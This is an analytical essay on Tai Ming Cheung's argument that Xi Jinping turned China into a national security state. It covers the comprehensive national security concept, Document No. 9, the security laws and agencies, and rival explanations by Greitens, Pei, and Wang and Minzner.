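# Tai Ming Cheung on Xi Jinping's Comprehensive National Security Concept and China's National Security State

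## What does Cheung mean by a national security state?

Tai Ming Cheung is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies China's armed forces, defence industry and technology policy. Since 2016 he has argued that Xi Jinping, who became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in late 2012, has turned a state that put economic growth first into one organised around security. Cheung calls the result a national security state.

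He came to the subject as a journalist, covering the region for the Far Eastern Economic Review from 1988 to 1993, and then worked as a political and business risk consultant in Asia until 2002. The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a University of California research network, appointed him director in 2012. IGCC's *Tai Ming Cheung* profile now lists him as co-director, though IGCC (2026) still called him director in a June news item.

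Cheung's first book dealt with the Chinese military's business ventures in the 1990s, according to The Wire China's *Tai Ming Cheung on Xi Jinping's Militarization of China* (2025). *Fortifying China* (2009) covered the defence economy, and *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) covered the "techno-security state", his term for a regime that uses innovation to serve security. He also edited *Forging China's Military Might* (2014) and co-edited *The Gathering Pacific Storm* (2018). He wrote *The Decisive Decade* (2023) with Tom Mahnken for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. CSBA's *Tai Ming Cheung* profile lists him as a senior fellow there. He makes his argument about the national security state mostly in shorter pieces: a 2016 article, a long 2020 essay, the policy brief *Inside China's Techno-Security State* (2022), another brief in 2023, and a 2025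 report on China's innovation model.

### From growth to security

In *The Chinese National Security State Emerges from the Shadows to Center Stage*, Cheung (2020) suggested that "national security Party-state" might be the more accurate name for what Xi is building, because China is a party-state. The Communist Party keeps its own hierarchy alongside the government's, and Party bodies direct state ones. The army and security policy as a whole both answer to Party commissions chaired by Xi. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* ranks the one for security policy, the Central National Security Commission, just below the Politburo and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's two highest decision-making groups.

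The older order of priorities dates from the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping made economic development the first priority and security a secondary one. Before that, Mao Zedong had ruled over what Cheung's 2016 article, *The Rise of the Chinese National Security State Under Xi Jinping*, calls a fortress-like military state, which is why Cheung writes of a "re-emergence". Security concerns interrupted the focus on growth in 1989, with the Tiananmen Square protests, and again in the mid-1990s, when tension with Taiwan came close to military conflict. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led the country between 1990 and 2012, looked for a better balance but still put growth first. By the early 2010s, in Cheung's account, economic agencies and officials dominated policymaking, and civil society, which was more tolerated than before, put some limits on the Party's power.

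The slogan makes Xi's change to this ranking sound more settled than it is in Cheung's writing. In 2016 Cheung thought the balance had apparently tipped "decisively" towards security, while growth remained a top concern that the leadership increasingly defined in terms of social stability. In 2020 he wrote that Xi had raised security to the same level as development, "if not higher". Evidence that the two rank equally is much easier to find than evidence that security ranks higher.

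### The comprehensive national security concept

The doctrine behind the change is the comprehensive national security concept (also translated as "overall" or "holistic"), which Xi presented on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Commission. The fullest official account is the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"). According to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, the government had published 173 white papers since 1991, regularly covering national defence, but this was the first devoted to national security. The government released only a short abstract in English.

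The concept ranks kinds of security in a set formula. The security of the people is its purpose, political security its root and economic security its foundation. Military, technological, cultural and social security serve as safeguards, and international security as a support. The most important term here is "political security". The State Council Information Office defines its core as the security of the regime and the political system, and most basically as upholding the Communist Party's leadership and hold on power. The office defines Party, people and state as a single community, which rules out any conflict between the people's security and the Party's survival, though a foreign reader might see one. It also says that anyone who tries to set the Party apart from the people will fail.

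Political security also explains how the other fields become security matters. Officials must keep risks in one field from spreading to another, and above all keep non-political risks from becoming political. For example, the failure of a small provincial bank is a financial problem, but if depositors protest and the protest spreads, it becomes a question about the Party's competence to rule. By this logic, officials should watch almost any trouble early, because they cannot know in advance which problems will spread.

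The second element is that Xi treats internal and external threats as one problem. Before Xi, according to Cheung, civilian agencies handled internal security, the military handled most external security, and occasional attempts to bridge the two achieved little. One example of the change is the response to the stock market crash of summer 2015, when the authorities arrested analysts, traders and even journalists, and warned of "black hands" behind the losses. Cheung lists this episode among the consequences of the new security posture, along with island-building in the South China Sea.

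The third is the pairing of security with development. "We not only emphasize development issues but also security issues," Xi told the Commission in April 2014. He used the better-known image of the two as "two wheels in the same driving mechanism" in a speech at an internet conference in December 2015. The 2025 white paper repeats that image. It calls high-quality development the "first priority" and national security the "top matter", and includes the line that a failure to develop is the greatest insecurity. Read literally, this wording gives the two equal weight, which fits poorly with the stronger version of Cheung's thesis. But Alexis von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*, a Swedish commentary on the text, points out that Chinese white papers are tools of public communication. This one appeared during a tariff fight with the United States and contains long assurances that China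 will stay open for business. A government addressing that audience would claim to balance security and development whichever it favored, so the wording is weak evidence for either side.

The list of fields has grown since 2014, when Xi named eleven: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, ecological, technological, information, nuclear and resource security. The 2015 National Security Law, which gave the concept legal form, added outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions, among others. The white paper lists twenty. It keeps ten of the original eleven under the same names, replaces information security with cyber security, and adds nine more: finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, artificial intelligence and data. The list ends with "and many other fields", and the State Council Information Office says the list will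 keep adjusting as society develops.

The office reports average life expectancy (79 years), the grain harvest (above 700 million tonnes in 2024) and the concentration of fine particles in the air (down 36 per cent since 2015) as matters of national security. It denies that it is stretching the idea too far or seeking absolute security. Yohei Goto (2025), writing for Japan's defence research institute in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, notes how broadly China defines the term, and it is hard to read the document otherwise. The document is less candid about domestic threats, which, as von Sydow observes, it describes vaguely while being specific about external ones. It sharply criticises Western "anti-China forces" and Taiwanese separatists, but its domestic passage mentions a recovery that is not yet firm, accidents and "vicious" crimes.

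Sheena Chestnut Greitens, an American political scientist, reports in China Leadership Monitor that a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has a research centre on the concept and has published a multivolume series on its dimensions.

### Two definitions

A state can adopt a doctrine like the Comprehensive National Security Concept without becoming a national security state, so Cheung needs to define the term to claim that China has become one. He has offered two definitions.

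In 2016 Cheung sorted national security states into three types. In a predatory security state, the security services use their power to take over lucrative parts of the economy. His example is Russia under Vladimir Putin. In a garrison state, the country is under severe external threat and the military is the dominant actor, as in Pakistan. In a control state, the political leadership keeps control and runs a sprawling system of interlocking agencies. The system handles internal and external security together and extends to the courts and the propaganda system. Cheung wrote that Xi was "actively establishing a comprehensive control state in China".

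Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, coined the term "garrison state" in the 1930s. He argued that advances in military technology would eventually lead military specialists to take control of the state. Cheung's evidence suggests that in China a civilian leader has instead subdued the military. By his account, the Party's control over the army had weakened when Xi took power, and generals were contesting influence over foreign policy. Xi then purged the officer corps and pulled authority back into the Party's military commission. A commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, nonetheless cites Cheung while calling China a garrison state, a type he had distinguished from China's in 2016. Cheung's 2020 essay may have made this mistake easier, because it introduces the national security state through Lasswell's work and leaves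 out the three types.

Cheung's 2020 essay places national security states on a spectrum from defensive to offensive. He remarks that other scholars had called China a security state without defining the term. He bases his spectrum on a debate in international relations theory between defensive realists, who hold that states mostly want enough power to be safe, and offensive realists, who hold that states want as much power as they can get. In Cheung's version, a purely defensive national security state accepts the status quo, builds strength from its own resources, concentrates on domestic security and its borders, and projects power abroad only briefly and in a limited way. A purely offensive one treats other states' gains as its own losses, relies heavily on pre-emptive or punitive force well beyond its borders, represses its own population harshly, and mobilises its economy and society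 behind its foreign policy. Cheung describes China as moving from a mainly defensive posture to a mixture of the two.

The two schemes cover different questions. The 2016 types describe who commands whom, and an observer can check much of that, such as whether security officials own large companies, whether generals overrule civilians, and which body appoints judges and directs the press. But the control state has no threshold. The Party supervised courts and newspapers long before Xi, so the label has to depend on how tightly the agencies now interlock, and Cheung gives no measure of that. The types can also overlap. The Chinese army of the 1990s, the subject of his first book, ran businesses, which is somewhat predatory behavior in a state that he classes as putting growth first.

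The spectrum describes how states behave, and some of this can also be measured, such as overseas bases, uses of force abroad, and the reach of police and surveillance at home. Cheung concedes that real states combine defensive and offensive traits. Since nearly every large country does, his claim about China is informative only if it is about which way China is moving along the spectrum.

Cheung's scale has a deeper problem, because a focus on domestic security marks its defensive end while severe domestic repression marks its offensive end. Xinjiang, the western region where Cheung says the authorities have detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs, therefore counts towards both. He would have done better to use two scales, one for repression at home and one for force abroad, since these can vary independently and a state that represses heavily at home but uses little force abroad has no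 clear place on a single scale.

Neither definition covers whether security ranks above growth, which is the main subject of Cheung's thesis. A control state could put growth first, as China arguably did for thirty years with many of the same agencies in place. A state on the offensive could do so too, if conquest made it richer. The ranking becomes visible only when the two goals conflict and the leadership has to give something up. Cheung opens his 2020 essay with such a case, the security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong that summer, curtailing the autonomy it had promised the city. Foreign governments protested sharply, and in his reading Beijing had made clear that it would press on whatever the consequences.

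## Why, in Cheung's account, did Xi put security first?

Cheung attributes the security turn to a change in how China's leader saw the world rather than to any single shock. In November 2012, in his last report as Party leader, Hu Jintao said the balance of international forces was moving in favour of peace. According to Cheung, the officials then running security policy also thought China's position was complicated but manageable. A year later the Party leadership announced plans for a national security commission. In April 2014 Xi told its first meeting that China faced "the most complicated internal and external factors" in its history.

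Cheung takes Xi to mean that the dangers are the most complex China has faced, though not the gravest. China had lived under American nuclear threats in the 1950s, and its border clashes with the Soviet Union in the late 1960s nearly became a full-scale war. On this reading, Xi worried more about internal threats than external ones, more about non-traditional threats such as terrorism and cybercrime than about armies, more about politics than geostrategy, and more about emerging threats than present ones, so a quiet year would not reassure him.

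It is less clear why Xi saw things so differently from Hu. Cheung points to Xi's long career in the provinces, which left him preoccupied with domestic and Party affairs. But Hu had been a provincial leader too, and was Party secretary in Tibet during the unrest of 1989. Xi also had some grounds for alarm when he took power, though nothing on the scale of Tiananmen. In 2016 Cheung mentioned heated confrontations with Japan over disputed islands and attacks by Uyghur separatists. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, adds that the authorities had reportedly discovered and broken up a network of American intelligence informants shortly before Xi became leader.

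### The Soviet lesson and Document No. 9

The best-documented motive is Xi's fear that his party would fall as the Soviet one had. Shortly after taking office he asked in a speech why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed, and answered that "their ideals and beliefs had been shaken". Minxin Pei traces this reasoning through Xi's other speeches in *China's Emerging Grand Strategy* (2026). Pei is a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College and edits China Leadership Monitor, which published Cheung's 2020 essay. In January 2013, by Pei's account, Xi told new members of the Central Committee that the Soviet party had lost an ideological struggle. People had come to reject its history, its organisations had stopped functioning, and it had lost control of the army. Exactly five years later Xi said that the Soviet party had taken power with 200,000 members, defeated Hitler with 2 million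 and lost power with 20 million, not one of whom had been man enough to resist.

Chinese scholars disagree about why the Soviet Union collapsed. Conservatives blame Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, while liberals blame the refusal to reform under Leonid Brezhnev and an arms race the country could not afford. Xi accepted an ideological explanation, which points towards censorship, indoctrination and a firm grip on the army. The liberal explanation might have led him to see growth and reform as the Party's best protection. Xi's belief could drive policy even if it was mistaken. Pei thinks he has missed the more important causes, and Cheung remarks that the China of the 2010s bore little resemblance to the decrepit Soviet Union of the 1980s.

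The bigger problem is that the Soviet collapse cannot by itself explain why policy changed around 2013. Pei says the Party has been obsessed with avoiding the Soviet Union's fate since 1991, but by Cheung's own account its leaders put growth first for two decades after that. Cheung therefore needs evidence that the new leaders acted on the Soviet lesson in a way their predecessors had not, and his best evidence is Document No. 9.

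Document 9 was a circular that the Party's General Office sent to officials in April 2013, five months after Xi took over. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained it, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation. The drafters condemned seven "false ideological trends": Western constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, neoliberal economics, Western ideas of journalism, "historical nihilism" (attacks on the Party's record), and doubts about China's reforms or its socialism. Cheung treats these as liberal ideas that had taken root under Jiang and Hu, but the doubts about socialism include complaints from the left that reform had gone too far. The drafters argued, much as Xi did about the Soviet Union, that ideological failure could cause major disorder just as economic failure could. They described petitions for political reform and calls for officials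 to disclose their assets as ways of stoking discontent with the Party.

I would be a mistake to read this as one more speech.

Document 9 was an internal instruction, not meant for publication, so its drafters had less reason to make a public case. It also predates the Commission, and a harsh crackdown on rights lawyers, journalists and academics followed it. Boehler, in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*, reported that Yang Tianshi, a scholar who advised the government, had accused the drafters of mistaking legitimate calls for reform for hostile activity. The text states that the central leadership had approved it, but ChinaFile's editors were unsure in 2013 whether it expressed the views of one faction or the whole leadership. Ten years of Xi's rule have largely settled that question, and ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) treats the circular as an early announcement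 of his programme.

### Dangers and opportunities

By 2015 officials had a standard list of threats, the "three major dangers". In his 2016 article Cheung took it from Admiral Sun Jianguo, a deputy chief of the military's General Staff, who was explaining the thinking behind China's first national security strategy. In 2020 Cheung matched each danger to one of the country's official core interests:

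| Danger | Core interest | What Cheung includes |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion, subversion and "splittism" | Sovereignty | Maritime disputes, Taiwan, unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang |
| Undermining of reform, development and stability | Development | Inequality, corruption, unemployment, resistance to Xi's reforms |
| Interruption of China's socialist system | Security | Threats to the Party's hold on power, including suspected Western attempts at regime change |

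Cheung considers the threat to the Party's power the most important. The order of topics in the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper fits this view. Its chapter on what security work provides begins with the Party's ruling position and does not reach territorial integrity until the fourth part.

Cheung finds it unusual that the list includes undermining reform, because this makes opposition to Xi's programme a threat to national security. In 2016 he thought the resistance came from state agencies and state-owned companies that stood to lose from change. If so, the doctrine gave Xi a way to act against his own bureaucracy. An admiral writing for the Party's theory journal would have been unlikely to list that motive.

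Sun also published the list late, in March 2015, well over a year after the leadership decided to create the Commission. One of his examples, the student-led protests in Hong Kong, dates from 2014. Such later events may have strengthened Xi's resolve, but they cannot have started the turn toward security.

Cheung pairs the dangers with the opportunities described in the "three unprecedenteds": China is closer than ever to the centre of the world stage, closer to the "great rejuvenation" of the nation, and more capable and confident of achieving its goals. He therefore sees the turn to security as a bid for world standing as well as a defence. Chinese leaders believed they had to be more assertive because the opportunity would not last and the United States would oppose them. Sun argued that without "struggle" Washington would never respect China's core interests.

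Ambition helps explain why China built fortified islands in the South China Sea, which a government worried only about its survival at home had little reason to do. But including ambition as a cause also makes the theory harder to test. If Xi turned to security both because China was vulnerable and because it was strong, it is hard to say what circumstances would have led him to choose differently.

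### The alleged plot

In 2020 Cheung wrote that "perhaps the biggest and most immediate impetus" was an apparent attempt by senior figures of the Hu era to block Xi's rise. Xi has accused five men. Zhou Yongkang ran domestic security and sat on the Politburo Standing Committee. Bo Xilai was a Politburo member and Party secretary of Chongqing, and Ling Jihua headed the Party's General Office. Generals Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong were vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. If men with influence over the police and the army had worked together against him, Xi had an obvious reason to bring both under his personal control.

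The public evidence of a coup plot is thin, and the accusations come from the side that won. In October 2016 Xi told the Central Committee that the five had "all engaged in political conspiracy activities", according to Huang's *Chinese president accuses fallen top officials of ‘political conspiracies’*. China Daily's *China's Xi lashes out at political cliques, election fraud* (2016) describes men who feigned obedience while forming cliques for selfish ends. These accusations fall short of an attempted coup. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President Xi Jinping 'Foiled Coup Plot' to Seize Control* reports that a year later a senior official, Liu Shiyu, went further and credited the anti-corruption campaign with foiling a coup plot. A Hong Kong news site took Liu to mean the same five and a sixth man, Sun Zhengcai.

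Xi's conduct is somewhat better evidence than these speeches. Johnson, in *President Xi’s Assault on China’s Security Services*, describes the arrest of the head of Beijing's state security bureau, apparently the first sitting official of that rank in the service to fall since 1983. In January 2015 the authorities detained Ma Jian, the long-serving head of counter-intelligence. A leader who distrusted his security services would act this way, but so might one who was consolidating power or had found real corruption. Johnson reports a wide range of speculation about Ma's case.

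Cheung concedes that "little is known" about the alleged attempt. His 2016 article, which calls perceived threats "a key driver", does not mention it. The omission may mean little, because the article, though published in December, refers to nothing later than the middle of that year, before Xi's speech.

Cheung calls a plot the biggest impetus but also says that no single shock caused the turn. These claims are compatible if "shock" means a sudden worsening of the country's position, which is what he is discussing when he rules one out. A plot would have threatened Xi rather than China. But it would still have been an event, so Xi would not merely have been taking a gloomier view of the same facts than his predecessor did. The plot could account for the purges and for Xi's wish to command the security services himself, but not for a doctrine that covers culture, food and the polar regions.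 To explain that breadth, Cheung still needs the Soviet lesson and the changed ranking of threats.

### Official words as evidence

Most of this evidence consists of what officials said, and they may have been justifying decisions already taken. Xi's explanation of the November 2013 reform plan is the closest to a statement of reasons from the time. He wrote that China faced "double pressure" to protect its sovereignty and interests abroad and its political security and stability at home, and that existing institutions could not cope. But he was arguing for a powerful new body that he would chair, and a leader who simply wanted more power could have written the same text. He also did not rank internal threats above external ones in that text. That ranking is Cheung's interpretation, though Greitens quotes a Chinese expert, Chen Xiangyang, who directs a research centre on Xi's doctrine and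 described the approach as "internal as main and external as auxiliary".

Warnings about foreign enemies are especially weak evidence of a change, because Chinese leaders have always made them. Pei quotes Deng warning in September 1989 that many people wanted to harm China, and Jiang and Hu repeated such warnings while pursuing growth.

### Other explanations

In *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, Wang and Minzner (2015) trace the growth of domestic security to the early 1990s. They built a database of the officials who oversaw the police, prosecutors and courts between 1978 and 2013. In the 1980s, a court president or chief prosecutor was as likely as a police chief to chair a province's Party committee for legal affairs. From the early 1990s, police chiefs dominated the post, and court presidents and chief prosecutors rarely held it.

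Their explanation does rest on a shock, the Tiananmen protests and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In February 1991 the leadership tied local officials' pay and promotion to public order, and failure to keep order could cancel out good work in other fields. By 2007 the national committee coordinating this effort had more than 40 member organisations, including the tourism agency and the central bank. A township official in Sichuan who resigned in 2013 complained that keeping order took up four months of the year.

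This undermines Cheung's picture of the earlier period, because growth did not simply come first if one outbreak of unrest could wipe out an official's record on it. Wang and Minzner also date the Party's move against rights lawyers to about 2005, under Hu, whereas Cheung emphasises Xi's crackdowns. They suggest that Xi's commission "may simply be the latest step" in a long evolution. However, their data cover only domestic security, and they call the concentration of power in Xi's hands unusual. Steady trends across 2012 in police rank, promotion rules and budgets would support their view, and official security spending did not speed up in Xi's early years. But sharp breaks at that point, such as one leader taking charge of both foreign and domestic security, support Cheung's account.

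Greitens is closer to Cheung, but she puts more weight on prevention and describes a gradual shift. In January 2016 Xi said that "nothing is possible without security and stability". By March 2023 he was calling security the foundation of development, and Greitens finds that such language had become more frequent. In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi mentioned security 91 times and gave national security its own section for the first time. He also praised the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method of getting local people to report and settle trouble before it spreads.

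A commitment to prevention would explain why a government might reorganise itself around security without first suffering a disaster. Officials would also find the case for prevention hard to disprove, since they can take calm as proof that it works and trouble as proof that they need more of it. Tighter control in fields where nothing has gone wrong would support Greitens's account, as would diplomacy aimed at protecting the regime at home. She gives the example of Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, who in July 2023 urged developing countries to support one another in maintaining "political and regime security".

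Pei places the decisive shift after the trade war with the United States that began in 2018. The Party's outline for the five-year plan adopted in 2015 still described a fairly benign world and put development first, although Xi's commission was already almost two years old. The 2020 outline put security at the centre. Xi told the 2017 congress that China's prospects were extremely bright, but told the 2022 congress that the country had faced blackmail, containment and blockades. Pei finds that Xi first spoke of a "new cold war" in January 2021 and used the phrase on 22 occasions between April 2021 and April 2026. Pei also notes that China seemed to have no plan for the first trade war but was ready for the second in 2025.

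This explains well when security began to compete seriously with growth in economic planning, but it cannot explain Document No. 9, the Commission or the 2015 National Security Law, which all came before the trade war. Pei also suggests that Xi's willingness to take risks in his first term helped to provoke the confrontation, which would make American hostility partly a result of the earlier turn toward security.

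The current truce in the trade war offers a way to test these accounts. If Xi put security first mainly because of conflict with the United States, a long calm should allow growth to regain some priority. If he mainly fears for the Party's survival at home, domestic controls should keep tightening even while relations with Washington improve.

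## What did Xi build, and how well does it work?

Xi came to power in 2012 as a relative newcomer to national politics, with little background in security. Earlier leaders had tried to remake the security agencies and failed, Cheung writes, because the agencies were too good at protecting their own interests. Xi therefore began indirectly, with a discipline campaign inside the Party. Investigators pursued bribery and embezzlement, but also breaches of "political discipline", such as political activity the Party had not authorised. An official under investigation is in a weak position to defend his ministry's interests, so the campaign reduced resistance before Xi reorganised the agencies.

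The campaign continued while Xi reorganised the civilian security agencies and then the military high command. Cheung describes the new system as resting on a commission at the top, a body of law, and a doctrine that sets out threats and priorities. This doctrine, the comprehensive national security concept, also supplied most of the content of China's first national security strategy in 2015.

### The Commission

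The Central National Security Commission reports to the Politburo Standing Committee. The Party charged it with writing and carrying out a security strategy, building up security law, setting principles and policies, and settling major security questions.

Outsiders know little about the Commission's membership. Cheung names Xi as chairman, with two deputies: Premier Li Keqiang and, "initially", Li Zhanshu, chairman of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He is wrong about Li Zhanshu, who ran the Party's General Office in 2014 and took over the legislature only in March 2018. The other original deputy was Zhang Dejiang, who chaired the legislature when the Commission began work. The error matters little to Cheung's argument, since each head of the legislature has served as a deputy. Greitens reports in *New Leaders in "National" Security after China's 20th Party Congress*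 (2023) that the current head, Zhao Leji, is also a deputy.

Official media reported no meetings of the Commission between its first, in April 2014, and one in April 2018, but it may still have been active. Xi addressed a symposium on national security work in February 2017, and the Commission seems to have met in the spring of 2020 without any public report. At the 2018 meeting, Xi said the Commission had "solved many tough problems" that had been on the agenda for years, but he did not name any, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Party committees at every level also became responsible at that meeting for supervising security work in their areas. Some provinces have their own commissions. Greitens mentions one in Liaoning that the provincial Party secretary chaired.

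Cheung doubts that the National Security Commission manages much day to day. In its first years, Xi filled key positions with people who knew little about security and probably could not coordinate soldiers, police and spies. Cheung concludes that the Commission looked more like a symbol of Xi's personal command than a working coordinator.

### The laws

Under the National Security Law of July 2015, national security means protecting the political regime, sovereignty, national unification, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, and the "sustainable and healthy development" of the economy and society. Almost any public policy could fall under this definition. The 1993 National Security Law dealt mainly with espionage. Legislators replaced it with a Counter-Espionage Law in 2014, which left its title free for the much broader 2015 law. Cheung quotes a New York Times description of the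 2015 law as partly "a call to arms aimed at defending the party's grip on power".

In practice, the authorities rely more on narrower laws. The legislature passed a Counter-Terrorism Law in 2015, a Cybersecurity Law and a law on foreign non-governmental organisations in 2016, and a National Intelligence Law in 2017. In 2023 it revised the Counter-Espionage Law, widening the definition of espionage. Meanwhile, the authorities detained employees of several foreign firms and restricted data that businesses and academics had used for research (Greitens 2025, *Counter-Espionage and State Security*). A revised law on state secrets took effect in May 2024. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has counted more than 20 specialised security laws passed under Xi, and more than 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses.

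Cheung thinks these laws give the state "unassailable legal authority to do anything it wants" at home. This probably overstates what the laws changed, because Chinese courts could not restrain the Party's security services before 2015 either. The laws changed more for people outside the services. The National Intelligence Law, for example, obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

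The Hong Kong national security law of 2020 is a separate statute. Beijing imposed it on the city to punish secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and set up its own office there to enforce it. Hong Kong's government had been unable to crack down effectively on the Occupy Central protests in 2014, which unnerved the leadership, and with the 2020 law Beijing bypassed that government. In 2023 Dong Jingwei, reportedly a vice-minister at the Ministry of State Security until then, became head of the enforcement office. The case is good evidence that Beijing can override a local government and withstand foreign protests, but weaker evidence that the agencies work well together, because Beijing mostly needed a decision at the top.

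### The agencies and their budgets

The largest civilian force is the police, or public security system, whose work ranges from traffic to cybersecurity. Cheung puts its strength at 1.6 million to 2 million, which is small for China's population. The Ministry of State Security, founded in 1983, handles intelligence and counter-espionage and has had to compete with the older and more powerful police ministry. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) focuses mainly on external threats, though leaders used it at home during the Cultural Revolution and in 1989. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force with a role between those of the army and the police. Xi placed it solely under the Central Military Commission in January 2018. Party political-legal committees oversee the police, state security, prosecutors and courts. Cheung also counts the Party's discipline inspectors as part of the security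 state. They are few but have power over officials in all the other agencies.

Between 2010 and 2018, public security spending rose by an average of 12.6 per cent a year and defence spending by 9.6 per cent. At those rates, the public security budget grew to about 2.6 times its original size and the defence budget roughly doubled. But total government spending also grew fast, and security's share of it held steady. Both budgets grew slightly more slowly in Xi's first six years. Cheung calls this surprising and infers that Xi's support for the national security state was "more equivocal" in funding than in policy.

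The official spending figures count against the claim that security now comes before growth, because a government that had changed its priorities would normally change its budget. But Cheung warns that the figures lack transparency and leave out major sources of funding. Xi's changes may also have been cheap, since he mostly arrested rivals, merged chains of command and passed laws, which cost little compared with hiring police. The figures stop in 2018, so they don't show what happened to spending after relations with the United States soured.

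### Command and coordination

In 2020, Cheung judged that Xi had clearly established central authority over the security apparatus he inherited, which Cheung calls a "big and awkward behemoth". It was less certain that anyone could manage its operations, because the agencies were secretive, competed fiercely and worked in isolation from one another. Xi also wanted them to prevent trouble rather than react to it. In January 2019 he told senior officials to watch for "black swans" (unforeseeable shocks) and "grey rhinos" (large dangers that people see coming but ignore). Prevention depends on good intelligence and analysis, but the police had relied on manpower and guesswork.

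The COVID-19 outbreak tested this a year later. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security and deputy director of the Commission's office, wrote in April 2020 that China's tough response showed Xi's foresight. He left out the first weeks, when the response was slow. Cheung blames a structural weakness of top-down systems, in which reports from below move up slowly or get ignored. Once the leaders had decided to act, the same system could concentrate people and resources very quickly. Both points seem right. The slow start is the more serious finding for a state that had just reorganised itself around early warning, although a new disease is harder to spot than a planned protest. Cheung wrote in September 2020, before the Shanghai lockdown of 2022 and the abrupt end of the controls that December, so he could judge only the opening phase.

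Cheung's essay does not discuss how the Ministry of State Security gained control of its own local branches, a reform that bears directly on his doubts. Schwarck (2024) reconstructs it in *The Power Vertical*. For the ministry's first 17 years, local Party committees chose the heads of state security bureaus, paid the staff and had to approve operations. In one city in Guangxi, local government covered administrative costs that averaged 40.4 million yuan a year between 1997 and 2004, while spending on operations, which the ministry helped to fund, averaged 1.43 million. Local leaders suppressed "bad news reports" that might embarrass them. Some also interfered with the vetting of foreign investment because they feared that security work would scare off foreign and Taiwanese businesspeople.

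A reform in 2000 put city bureaus under provincial ones. In about 2016 or 2017, the ministry took charge of the provincial bureaus, including their personnel, budgets and oversight. Schwarck considers this probably the most important change in China's civilian intelligence system since 1983. The evidence that it happened is fairly good. In 2019 the head of Sichuan's bureau described "vertical leadership by the central government", and in September 2024 Chen Yixin told new provincial chiefs to put vertical management into practice. The evidence about its results is weaker, because Schwarck infers better joint operations and less local obstruction mainly from what followed the 2000 reform.

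If he is right, coordination has improved inside one agency but perhaps not between agencies, because local Party committees no longer control the bureaus that do much of the security work they are supposed to supervise. The bureaus keep seats on local security and political-legal committees, so they probably still take some requests from local government.

Greitens gives an example of the same problem at the top. The Ministry of State Security was an early target of Xi's purges, partly because Zhou Yongkang, the fallen security chief, had reportedly had great influence there. It has since become far more prominent. In 2023 its minister took charge of closer scrutiny of foreign businesses, and that summer it opened a public social media account. Analysts judge that hackers linked to it have probably overtaken the army's in skill and range. While Premier Li Qiang and economic officials were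 telling foreign executives at the China Development Forum that China was open for business, the ministry posted a warning about spying by foreign consultancies. Greitens suggests that either the two sides had failed to coordinate or the ministry was willing to contradict the premier in public. The Commission exists to prevent such failures of coordination, while a willingness to contradict the premier would mean that security officials felt safe ignoring the head of government.

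### Loyalists or professionals?

Cheung tests whether the system depends on Xi or on institutions by looking at who is in the leader's inner circle for security. He takes many political loyalists with little security experience as a sign of personal rule, and a majority of security professionals as a sign that institutions are taking hold. By his count, loyalists held three of seven places in Xi's first term and five of eight in his second, a rise from 43 to 63 per cent.

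These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. If the 15 labels, eight of them "loyalist", were assigned at random, the first-term group of seven would include three or fewer loyalists about 40 per cent of the time. Cheung counted the whole inner circle rather than a sample, so his figures can still describe what Xi did. But they depend on how he classified each person, and reclassifying one loyalist in the second group would cut its loyalist share to half. He does not name the people he counted.

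We can try the test on Xi's third term using Greitens's profiles of the leaders who took office after the 2022 congress. The posts included here are a guess at which ones Cheung would choose.

| Official | Post after the congress | Security background | Link to Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Leji | Vice-chairman of the Commission | Headed the Party's discipline commission, 2017–2022 | Weaker than most of the Standing Committee |
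| Cai Qi | Director of the Party's General Office | Former deputy director of the Commission's office | Few political ties of his own |
| Chen Wenqing | Head of the Central Political-Legal Commission | Police and state security since the 1980s | Ties to Fujian, where Xi once worked |
| Chen Yixin | Minister of State Security | Political-legal work from 2018 | Senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang |
| Wang Xiaohong | Minister of Public Security | Career police officer | Ties to Fujian |
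| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman, Central Military Commission | Career soldier | Close ally |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman, Central Military Commission | Career soldier | Earlier post in Fujian |

Under Cheung's definition, only Cai Qi and perhaps Chen Yixin would count as loyalists without much security experience. That would mean Xi's personal rule had weakened sharply since his second term, which is hard to believe. If being close to Xi is enough to count as a loyalist, six of the seven qualify. The test fails because it treats loyalty and expertise as alternatives, and by 2022 Xi had been in power long enough to find people with both. A better test might be what happens to a professional who loses Xi's trust.

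### The techno-security officials and the purges

Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, pointed to the rise of a "techno-security faction" of four men with careers in the defence industry or weapons procurement whom the 2022 congress put on the 24-member Politburo. He calls their share of the seats the highest ever and gives it as nearly 20 per cent, though four out of 24 is closer to 17.

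Ma Xingrui came from the space industry and became Party secretary of Xinjiang. He lost that post in July 2025, before Cheung's report appeared. In July 2026 the Party expelled him for bribery and other offences and sent his case to prosecutors, according to Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026). In September the Party also expelled General Zhang Youxia, who had run weapons procurement for the PLA, and General Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. Investigators said the two had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

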